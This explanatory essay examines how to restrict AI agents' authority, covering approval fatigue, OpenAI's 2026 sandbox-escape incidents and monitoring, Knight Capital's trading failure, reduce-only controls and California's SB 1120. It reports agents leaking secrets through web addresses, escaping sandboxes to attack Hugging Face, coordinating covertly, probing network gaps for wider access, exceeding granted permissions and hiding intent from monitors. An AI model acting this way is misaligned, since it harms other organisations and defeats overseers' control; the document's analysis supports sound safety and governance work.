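An agent that can only read may still disclose what it reads. To open a web page, a program sends the page's address to the server that hosts it. If the agent finds a password in a configuration file, it can add the password to the end of an address and request that page. The request counts as a read, and the page need not exist, but whoever runs the server will have the password in their logs. Anthropic tested its classifier on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, including some that used this method, and the classifier missed 5.7% of all the attempts.

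An attacker can also put instructions in the text an agent reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. To reduce this risk, Codex by default searches a stored index of the web instead of fetching live pages. This should also make it harder for the agent to send a message out through a web address, since the request doesn't reach the outside site.

Reading also costs money. Lemkin's first three and a half days on his project added $607.70 to a $25 monthly plan, and an agent that only plans still runs up model charges. A badly written query can slow a database while customers are using it.

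It can even be hard to tell which commands only read. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, has commands that normally just display information but write a file if given an output option. OpenAI's documentation lists such options among those that need approval in its stricter setting.

For confidential data, it may make more sense to restrict what the agent does after reading it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a gate that tracks what the agent has done during a session. Once the agent has read a confidential file, the gate can block it from sending anything outside the company, even a message that would have been allowed before. Tallam has tested the software that makes these decisions but not a full system with a live agent, so it is still unclear how often such a rule would interfere with ordinary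 work.

### How approval requests wear people out

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but nearly all the requests may deserve approval. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which isn't subject to boredom, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

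*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the review task with figures from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review, of which the automated reviewer rejected 7. A person reviewing them instead would have to read about a hundred harmless requests for each one worth stopping.

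Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of fatigue. The testers did coding work with an agent without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

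These figures come from Anthropic and support its own product, and the testers risked little because the code and data were not theirs. An engineer protecting a real customer database would probably do better than 13.6%. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because they stayed the same throughout.

Some people also avoid the approval requests altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and that 43% of active command-line users had a broad standing rule, such as one allowing any command that begins with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything the user can, such a rule removes most of the protection. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules inside OpenAI, along with one that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with no restrictions.

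By contrast, users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents. Some of those rejections must be about taste or design rather than safety, but they suggest that people do read requests that are infrequent and substantial.

### Granting permission by class of action

The main objection to a planning-only agent is that it loses much of what makes a coding agent useful. Programmers find out whether a change works by running it, and an agent that cannot edit or run anything has to guess. Asking for approval at every step lets the agent act but ties up a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says users cannot "kick off a large task and walk away". If users respond by switching to bypass mode, they may be less safe than under a looser restriction that they would have kept.

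One reply is to set permissions by class of action, such as reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, according to how much harm each could do and how easily someone could undo it. In a project like Lemkin's, the agent could freely read and rewrite the app's code, because version control keeps earlier copies, and could delete anything in the development database. It could send email only to a test address and spend only up to a daily limit. Deletions in the production database would go through a proposal queue, and there should be few enough for a person to read each one.

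Claude Code's auto mode allows edits inside the project partly because users can review them in version control. OpenAI lets its own Codex agents connect to expected network destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Three actions that auto mode blocked inside Anthropic show that an action's class alone does not determine its risk. In the first, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Both steps involved sending the report, but the second would have shown it to strangers. In the second, someone had asked the agent for read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control. In the third, it tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors.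 A permission for each class therefore needs a limit on where the action goes or how much it affects.

Tallam lists six things a gate can do besides allowing or blocking an action: pausing, escalating to a person, narrowing the permission, modifying the action, deferring it and rolling it back. In the billing case, the gate could have narrowed the agent's request to the read-only role, and the work would have continued without interruption.

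Automated reviewers can handle the uncertain cases, but they also make mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of its classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Usually it had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. Anthropic concedes that someone who carefully reviews every action could be worse off with auto mode, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Auto-review never checks actions inside the sandbox, so an agent can use any live password left there without review.

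## OpenAI in 2026: suspending tool use after agents reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when some of the agents escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI took certain tools away from the models in its research clusters, the linked computers on which it trains and tests them. It then restored the tools for one piece of work at a time.

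Most of the published account comes from OpenAI, but METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI systems for safety, investigated the agents' behaviour using data the company shared. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that 700 of them later took part in the attack; OpenAI therefore could not have dealt with this by switching off one faulty agent.

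According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had intended them to stay in the sandbox. OpenAI was therefore relying heavily on the sandbox to contain them.

### Why OpenAI drew the line at tools

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the first restriction. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused inference by its frontier (most advanced) models in the research clusters, for any run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Inference, or running a model to get an output, also happens during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, so the restriction must have interrupted some training as well as testing.

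A model without tools can still write a program that attacks a website, but the program is only text until something runs it. A model that can execute code can run the program itself, and with an internet connection the attack can reach another company. Removing the tools therefore blocks most consequential actions while leaving most of the advisory output. OpenAI doesn't put it in these terms, but it says it had considered internal deployments and large reinforcement learning runs its riskiest work because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

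Tool access is also a convenient basis for restrictions in an emergency. Engineers can look up whether a run can execute code, but finding out whether a model would misuse that ability could take weeks of research. OpenAI could therefore impose the restriction before anyone knew why the agents had behaved as they did.

A model without tools could still affect other systems, because other software has to read what it writes. For example, a program that grades a model's answers might have a flaw that lets a specially written answer take control of it. OpenAI's later isolation rules cover such software as well as the code that models write.

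The restriction applied to research clusters, not the products customers use, and it did not cover models that only produced text. OpenAI restored "a more limited and secure path for code execution fairly quickly", but it does not give a date or explain why code execution came back before the internet tools. One likely reason is that code can run on a machine with no outside connection, where an agent can do little harm as long as the isolation holds.

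### Reviewing each workload

OpenAI then reviewed its workloads (training runs, tests and other jobs) one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes first. Reviewing each one takes longer than restarting everything on a single date, but a coding test that already runs on an isolated machine can resume before one that downloads software from the internet.

On 7 August the company found a separate reason for restrictions when tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main document on dangerous capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* explains that a model at this level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own. Astra had not taken part in the July attack, which Axios' *OpenAI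 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes to another unreleased model. OpenAI was restricting Astra because the existing environments no longer offered enough assurance for a model with its possible capabilities.

By 18 August, some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new requirements, but a significant number of its workloads were still paused. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.) It gives no reason for this order, but it may have wanted to avoid delaying research that would produce the evidence it needed to lift the restriction. Its largest reinforcement learning run was on hold until smaller training runs and evaluations had tested the safeguards and produced more evidence of alignment.

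Safety work still had to meet the same requirements as all other work. The July attack had begun in an evaluation, and testing whether a model will misbehave requires giving it some opportunity to do so.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) accurately describes this as a pause in "some aspects" of training. The pause was less selective than the tool restriction because it covered a whole method of training. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed it but told reporters that slowing down should mean giving a laboratory enough time to meet a safety standard, not imposing a fixed delay. The workload review fits that description better than the two-week pause, although OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its environments and monitoring.

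According to The Next Web, Anthropic had argued days earlier that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its own safeguards held. Both companies seem to agree that the decision should depend on the safeguards, so they disagree largely about how much evidence is enough to show that the safeguards work.

### What a run needed before it could resume

OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for any workload that ran code written by a model. It also separated riskier workloads from the internet so that breaching a single workload, or a service it used, would not be enough to reach the internet. Engineers removed some potentially vulnerable shared services and cut back permissions that were always on.

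The other main requirement was monitoring, which OpenAI had not previously applied to every run that used tools. Monitoring now had to cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, it had to cover all inference with tools, including everyday use by staff.

The monitoring works in stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word or piece of a word it generates at each step.
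2. If a detector finds something suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing a concern.
4. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity.

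The last rule rightly makes stopping the default, since staff who are still unsure after half an hour should stop the run. But it only works if staff follow it, and if both periods run their full length, an agent can continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble. The monitoring is therefore more like a detector that triggers a restriction than a gate that blocks actions beforehand.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes additional compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. The Next Web notes that the company has not disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot work out how much compute the monitoring takes overall. A spokesperson said customers would not pay for the monitoring.

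The detectors can also miss things. OpenAI found in earlier research that monitoring a model's reasoning does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead the model to hide its intent. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged in August that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives.

OpenAI appears to have used a similar approach with a model that worked on problems for long periods. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company halted staff access after the model took actions that users had not authorised. OpenAI turned those incidents into new tests, did further alignment work and rebuilt parts of the monitoring before restoring restricted access. Earlier models had tended to stop when they reached a limit, but this one kept probing, which makes an imperfect barrier much less useful.

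### The incident of 20 September

The new controls were partly in place when another agent reached an outside system. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's report. On 20 September an agent in a training run was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tested its network access, found a gap in the restrictions and used that gap to contact another company's public chatbot.

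The agent sent a test question, then 18 more. Fourteen of these contained clues from the task, and in the other four the agent asked for ways to get wider access to the internet. The clues came from a public post, so the agent probably disclosed little of value, but it could have sent confidential material the same way.

OpenAI had allowed the run based on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The September incident showed that the model could reach the internet. The second assumption was more accurate, since monitoring produced an alert, but staff had expected the run to stop automatically and it did not.

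OpenAI stopped the run manually and decided not to resume training that model, even though the training had already penalised the behaviour correctly. It then announced a wider pause for its most capable models, to last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming (deliberately trying to break through its own defences).

### Whether the pause covered all training

OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". The words "with tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference. If they apply only to inference, the pause would also cover other training and evaluation that involved no tools.

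| Work on one of the most capable models | If the words apply to all three | If they apply only to inference |
|---|---|---|
| Training in which the model runs code or searches the web | Paused | Paused |
| Training on text alone | Continues | Paused |
| A written mathematics test without tools | Continues | Paused |
| Running code for a member of staff | Paused | Paused |
| Answering a colleague's question in text | Continues | Continues |

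Journalists read the sentence both ways. Business Standard reported that OpenAI had paused all training and evaluation, as well as tool-based use. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training with tools, and said the company had not made the exact scope clear.

The reference to tool use more likely applies to training, evaluation and inference alike. OpenAI said it paused because an agent had reached the live internet, which a model training on text alone cannot attempt. In August the company had also defined its monitoring in terms of tool use in all three activities. When it announced that work had resumed, it mentioned reinforcement learning and inference but not the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text without using tools. It would probably have mentioned that stage if it had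 stopped too.

There is only weak evidence for the broader reading. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a post of 23 October in which OpenAI says it "paused frontier training", without mentioning tools. But the post also doesn't mention tools when it says OpenAI resumed inference, although on either reading the September pause covered only inference that used them. The post seems to leave out the qualification throughout, so its absence from the phrase about training proves little. The original sentence remains ambiguous, and OpenAI could have avoided this by listing what was still allowed.

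### Two and a half hours to stop a run

According to Business Standard, staff stopped the September run about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The full delay would then also include the time the reviewer took to respond. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* counts the two and a half hours from the alert itself. On either count, the run continued for about five times the half hour that the August rule allows for clearing a serious alert.

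The failed automatic stop led to confusion about whether anyone should have stopped the run. Staff may have assumed the run was allowed because it was still going. If so, their reliance on the automatic stop made them slower to stop the run manually. Under the August rule, they should have treated the confusion as a reason to pause.

The chatbot answered the test question in less than 20 seconds. At that rate, a single agent could exchange about 450 questions and answers in the two and a half hours before staff stopped it, or about 90 in half an hour, and many agents may be running at once.

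A late stop can prevent more damage when the damage takes many steps. An agent can leak a password or delete a database with one command, long before anyone reads the alert. An attack that hundreds of agents have to organise takes longer, and stopping them within an hour might prevent the worst of it. Stopping a training run also keeps the model from learning more from what it has just done. OpenAI went further and abandoned the model.

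Only a control that acts beforehand can prevent harm that takes a single step. OpenAI already had such a control on the most obvious route, and it blocked the agent's direct attempt to contact the chatbot. The agent then used a route that had no such control. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access, and it now allows certain network requests only to approved destinations. Monitoring then has to deal only with what gets past these blocks.

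### What resumed in October

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October and announced this more than three weeks later in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days, counting from 20 September. That may overstate the wider pause, because OpenAI said in September that it had stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest, a decision it announced on 25 September.

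The models got their tools back, including web browsers, coding environments and software for operating a computer, but what they could reach with them remained limited. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages, where agents can practise browsing without reaching real websites and can communicate only with authorised agents. OpenAI says training and "most evaluation" do not need the live internet, which leaves room for exceptions in some tests.

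The agent in the September incident had already been working in an offline world, though some news reports presented the idea as new. In October, OpenAI mainly changed how firmly it enforced the isolation. Since July, the restriction had shifted from whether a model could use tools to what its tools could reach. If the isolation works, this is a more useful restriction, because a model can learn to write and test code without being able to affect another company.

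OpenAI tested the isolation by having teams of its own agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, along with mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. Some of these let them reach the live internet. After July the company had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging and checking identities, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of those services. OpenAI says it patched software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming.

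Sydney von Arx, the founder of an AI safety organisation called Nightingale, had asked in September whether OpenAI would find the root cause or only patch the problem and restart. OpenAI did more than close one gap. But it found many weaknesses besides the September gap, and nobody can show that it found them all, which supports her concern.

OpenAI reported that it found no easy way agents could have reached the internet without its monitors detecting them. There could still be a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would detect. Detection is much less useful if stopping the run again takes hours, so the value of this finding depends on the improved shutdown system. OpenAI has published little evidence of how fast that system now works.

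The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The reviewers confirmed much about the July attack and about weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, but nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed the September timings, the 20% overhead or the October test results.

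OpenAI has continued to treat research separately from other uses. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes containing models in sandboxes during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff use them, and protecting against misuse once customers have them.

OpenAI has set no end date for its ban on live internet access during frontier training. It plans to keep the ban until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget points out that the company has not said what those improvements would be. The September pause, by contrast, had two stated conditions, so outsiders could at least ask whether OpenAI had met them.

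## Automated trading: blocking new orders while allowing cancellations

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading program and lost more than $460 million. OpenAI took more than three times as long to stop its September run. Knight's program was ordinary software, not AI. The firm had no planned way to stop the program from placing orders and had not decided when staff should disconnect it from the market.

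### How Knight's program kept trading

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of these findings. The SEC traced the loss to SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

SMARS still contained code for a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

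In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting started Power Peg, which kept sending small orders after the customers' orders were complete.

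SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, meaning that it didn't own them and would have to buy them back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors got better or worse prices than they should have.

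Senior staff noticed when the market opened that a large position was building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the program placing the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

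The technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. They tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which started Power Peg on those servers as well. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. SMARS normally handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it would also have interrupted genuine customer orders. That may have made staff reluctant to disconnect it, although the SEC does not report that it did.

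From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

### Limits that block an order before it leaves

The market access rule, 15c3-5, was meant to prevent this and had applied to Knight since July 2011. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires brokers to have controls that reject any order that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders with an implausible price or size and, according to SEC guidance, orders that look like duplicates.

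Most of Knight's checks came before orders reached SMARS, where the extra orders began. A gate has to come after the last component that could introduce an error. The SEC's example was a control that compares the orders leaving SMARS with those that entered it. Knight also had a price limit, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, as all 212 were.

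A capital limit on orders leaving the firm would have stopped the trading early, even if nobody at Knight knew about Power Peg. Staff needed to understand the fault to repair it, but a major advantage of simple limits is that a program can add up the firm's exposure and reject orders that exceed the limit before anyone has diagnosed the cause.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. The $12 million settlement ended what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had missed an earlier chance to look for the gap after one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading in October 2011 and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send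 erroneous orders.

A limit is inadequate if it is too high or has too many exceptions. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists both problems among the examination findings in its *Market Access Rule*. Some firms set unreasonable capital thresholds for their trading desks, and others exempted certain types of order from their price controls.

### Kill switches and what they leave behind

The European Union requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality". *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the EU regulation that the UK has kept, requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. This lets it cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest alone. If Knight's trades had been labelled in a similar way, its staff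 might have seen where the growing position came from.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, was asked whether this means a single button for the whole firm. It answered in *Kill functionality* (2017) that separate systems may have separate switches and procedures, as long as one decision can withdraw all orders or any subset of them. It also recommended gradual procedures to limit the risk of disorderly markets. Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. If a firm of that size withdrew every order at once, other investors might find few people to trade with.

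Exchanges also need a kill switch. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), in the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, requires them to cancel a member's orders on request if a technical problem prevents the member from cancelling them itself. This gives the firm a second way to cancel orders when its own software has failed.

A kill switch of this kind only cancels waiting orders, so a program like SMARS could send thousands more a moment later unless something also blocks new ones. It also doesn't undo completed trades. When Knight stopped sending orders, it still held about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold short.

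Some trading venues therefore offer narrower restrictions. In a cancel-only state, the venue accepts cancellations but no new orders. Under a reduce-only rule, it also accepts new orders that shrink an existing position, but not orders that enlarge or reverse it.

### A falling position

Suppose a firm's trading program has bought 1,000 shares at $50 each. The price has fallen to $45, and the program has an order waiting to buy 500 more at $44. The firm then discovers a fault in the program and has to choose how to restrict it. The price later falls to $40.

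| Restriction | The waiting order to buy 500 shares | Selling the 1,000 shares | Loss with the price at $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the program and everything it has sent | Goes through at $44 | Blocked | $12,000 |
| Cancel-only | The firm cancels it | Blocked | $10,000 |
| Reduce-only | The firm cancels it | Allowed | $5,000, if the firm sells at $45 |

Freezing everything gives the worst result, although it looks like the most cautious choice. The exchange still has the buy order, so the firm buys more of a falling share while its program is switched off. Under the cancel-only rule, the firm avoids that purchase but cannot sell the shares it already has. Only the reduce-only rule allows it to sell them, which it must do to reach the safe state, a smaller position.

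If the price had recovered instead, selling at $45 would have been a mistake. But a reduce-only rule allows the firm to sell without forcing it to, and a person can make the decision if nobody trusts the program to.

The rule also limits what a faulty program can do. If the program sent sell orders in an endless loop, a reduce-only gate would let through sales totaling 1,000 shares and reject the rest. The gate would have to reject a single order to sell 1,500 shares or cut it to 1,000, because the last 500 would leave the firm short and exposed to a rise in the price.

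To enforce this, the gate has to count orders still waiting as well as the shares the firm holds. If the firm holds 1,000 shares, two orders to sell 1,000 would each look acceptable, but together they would leave it 1,000 shares short. If an order to sell 600 is already waiting, the gate should allow only 400 more. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits that ignored waiting orders. The gate also needs an up-to-date count of the firm's shares, which Knight's monitoring screen could not provide during heavy trading.

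A reduce-only gate without a price limit would allow the program to sell all 1,000 shares for $1 each. The gate would also have to consider positions that offset each other. If the firm held both the shares and a contract that gains value when they fall, selling the contract would reduce one position but increase the firm's total risk, so the gate would have to assess the two together.

Even cancelling is not always safe. The firm might have a protective order that sells its shares automatically if the price reaches $42, and cancelling everything would remove it. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, the manual for a commercial trading system, describes a page where users can cancel orders by account, trader, algorithm or contract, and can limit the cancellation to buy orders or sell orders. By cancelling only buy orders, the firm could remove the order to buy 500 shares and keep the protective sale.

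### Authority that depends on current evidence

All these restrictions leave open when to impose them. At Knight, that depended on people noticing a problem and agreeing what to do about it. Shajari's scheme would instead have software adjust an agent's authority when evidence starts or stops applying to present conditions. For a trading agent, it works as follows:

1. The owner has a test result for the agent. In Shajari's sample settings, the result applies only while market conditions are normal or somewhat elevated, the price data is no more than 30 seconds old, and the agent is running the model that was tested.
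2. The result supports two claims, that the model is sound and that the trading strategy is sound. Seven other claims, on matters such as the broker connection and the risk controls, need their own evidence. If all nine hold, the software treats the agent as fit to trade by itself.
3. A policy sets what the agent may do, depending on which claims hold. It can combine the owner's rules with those of a regulator or employer.
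4. The owner separately sets a ceiling, which the policy cannot exceed however good the evidence is.

In the main test, the ceiling was $30,000 an order, and in a normal market the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. Shajari then changed the market to a type the evidence did not cover. The test result was still valid but no longer applied, so the claims that depended on it failed. The agent lost its authority to trade live, but it could still analyse shares, make recommendations, and propose simulated orders of up to $1,000 for a person to approve. When the market returned to normal, the agent regained its authority.

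Shajari's scale also has a step between these two levels, at which the agent can place an order once a person has approved it. The policy in this test skipped that step. A more risk-tolerant policy, given the same evidence and the same change in the market, let the agent keep trading live on its own, with a $5,000 limit. People therefore still decide how much risk is acceptable, and the scheme applies their decision even if it is a poor one.

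Restricting an agent to recommendations would be a problem if its shares were losing value. The agent could not take any consequential action itself, so a person would have to cancel its waiting orders and sell its shares, probably during the same disruption that triggered the restriction.

An owner could avoid this, because Shajari lists cancelling an order, reducing a position and closing a position as separate actions from placing an order. But the sample settings do not let the agent reduce or close a position, and the scheme denies any consequential action that is not explicitly permitted. Under those settings, a market halt withdraws only the permission to place orders, which leaves the agent in something like a cancel-only state. An owner who wants a reduce-only state has to add it to the settings beforehand.

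### Orders approved before the change

Shajari's version numbers are meant to catch orders that an agent sent for execution before its authority shrank. If an $8,000 order approved under version 41 is still waiting when the limit falls from $10,000 to $1,000, the version becomes 42 and the last gate rejects the order. The agent can't just change the version number on the order. It has to request approval again, which would be refused because $8,000 exceeds the new limit.

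This could also block an order the firm needs. If the queue contained a sale of the falling position, that order would also carry the number 41, and the gate would reject it along with the purchase. Shajari's software has one version number for all of an agent's authority, so any change to that authority cancels every outstanding approval. Shajari suggests separate versions for different tasks or kinds of action as a future extension. Without them, an owner would need a quick way to approve protective sales again.

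An approval can also become outdated while the agent's general authority stays the same. For example, a compliance officer might clear the $8,000 order and then withdraw the clearance, while the agent's limit stays at $10,000. The version number would still match. Shajari proposes a second number to cover such cases but has not implemented it.

If the agent's authority shrinks in the short interval between the gate's check and the broker's acceptance of the order, the order still goes through. Checking at the last moment shortens the interval, but the broker would have to help close it completely, for instance by checking the version number itself as it accepts the order. Once the broker has irrevocably accepted an order, a new version number cannot undo it, and the firm may have to make an offsetting trade.

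### What Shajari's tests covered

In the test of outdated approvals, the agent received approval under version 1, then its authority shrank and the version changed to 2. The gate rejected the order, and the simulated broker received nothing. When Shajari made an irrelevant change to a dashboard's colour theme, the existing approval correctly remained valid. In other tests, replacing the model reduced the agent's authority, and the software refused an options order because the agent had permission to trade only shares.

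These results show that the rules work as written in a trading prototype. In the main test of outdated approvals, the order went straight to the gate instead of waiting in a real queue, and the simulated broker did not reproduce delayed replies or repeated requests. Shajari, an independent researcher, designed the scheme, the software and the tests, and has applied for patents on related ideas. The preprint does not compare the scheme with a well-built but simpler alternative, such as approvals that expire after a few seconds, so it is unclear whether the scheme would prevent more bad trades.

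The tests also do not measure how often the scheme would restrict an agent unnecessarily. Shajari points out that an attacker could create alarming evidence to make an agent lose its authority. In finance that could be expensive, because an agent that cannot trade cannot protect its positions. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) propose a related design for banks, in which software can also revoke an agent's authority. They would judge it partly by its rate of false containment and by the delays and lost business it causes. They have not tested it in a working bank either.

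Evidence-based authority alone probably would not have saved Knight. The firm's tests of its new code did not apply to the eighth server, which was still running the old code, so in principle the scheme could have withdrawn that server's authority to trade. But the software would have needed a record of what each server was running, or access to the 97 emails that staff did not act on. A capital limit applied to orders as they left the firm would not have required this information.

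## Health insurance: software may approve treatment but not refuse it

Health insurers in California use software to review requests for treatment, but since January 2025 only a licensed clinician can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. The restriction on software is one-way, like a reduce-only rule, which lets a trading program shrink a position but not enlarge it.

American insurers often require prior authorization, which means they must approve a scan, an operation or a stay in a nursing facility before they will pay for it. The patient's doctor sends a request with the relevant medical records, and the insurer checks the request against its criteria for medical necessity. Software can read the records and compare them with the criteria much faster than a person.

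### What SB 1120 allows and forbids

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Without the ban on modifying care, software could still refuse part of a treatment, for example by approving 10 sessions of physiotherapy when the doctor asked for 20.

The clinician who decides must be competent in the medical issues the request raises, and must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's relevant medical history and individual circumstances. If the clinician refuses the request, the insurer must explain the clinical reasons and give the doctor the clinician's name and a direct telephone number.

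Software can still do much of the preparation, but it must take account of the individual patient and may not base its conclusion solely on a group dataset, such as recovery times for other people with the same fracture. Insurers must let regulators inspect the software and must periodically review its accuracy.

The law does not expressly say that software may approve treatment, but its list of forbidden actions omits approval, which suggests that approval is allowed. However, the law also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to clinicians, and an approval looks like such a determination. Tobey, Birrane and Kopans (2024), in *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, read the law as barring software from these determinations in general. The California Department of Insurance's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization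 Management* (2025), repeats both rules without reconciling them.

The more permissive reading fits better with the same law's rules for human reviewers, which let an insurer's staff approve a request but allow only a licensed clinician to deny or modify one.

### Why the restriction runs one way

If software wrongly approves a back injection, the insurer pays for an unnecessary treatment, but if it wrongly refuses one, the patient stays in pain. The insurer can find wrong approvals through audits, and it has the staff and a financial reason to do so. A patient has to realise that the refusal was a mistake and then appeal while ill.

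Few patients appeal when an insurer denies a claim. Josh Becker, the state senator who introduced SB 1120, cited national figures showing that insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed less than 0.2% of them, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025).

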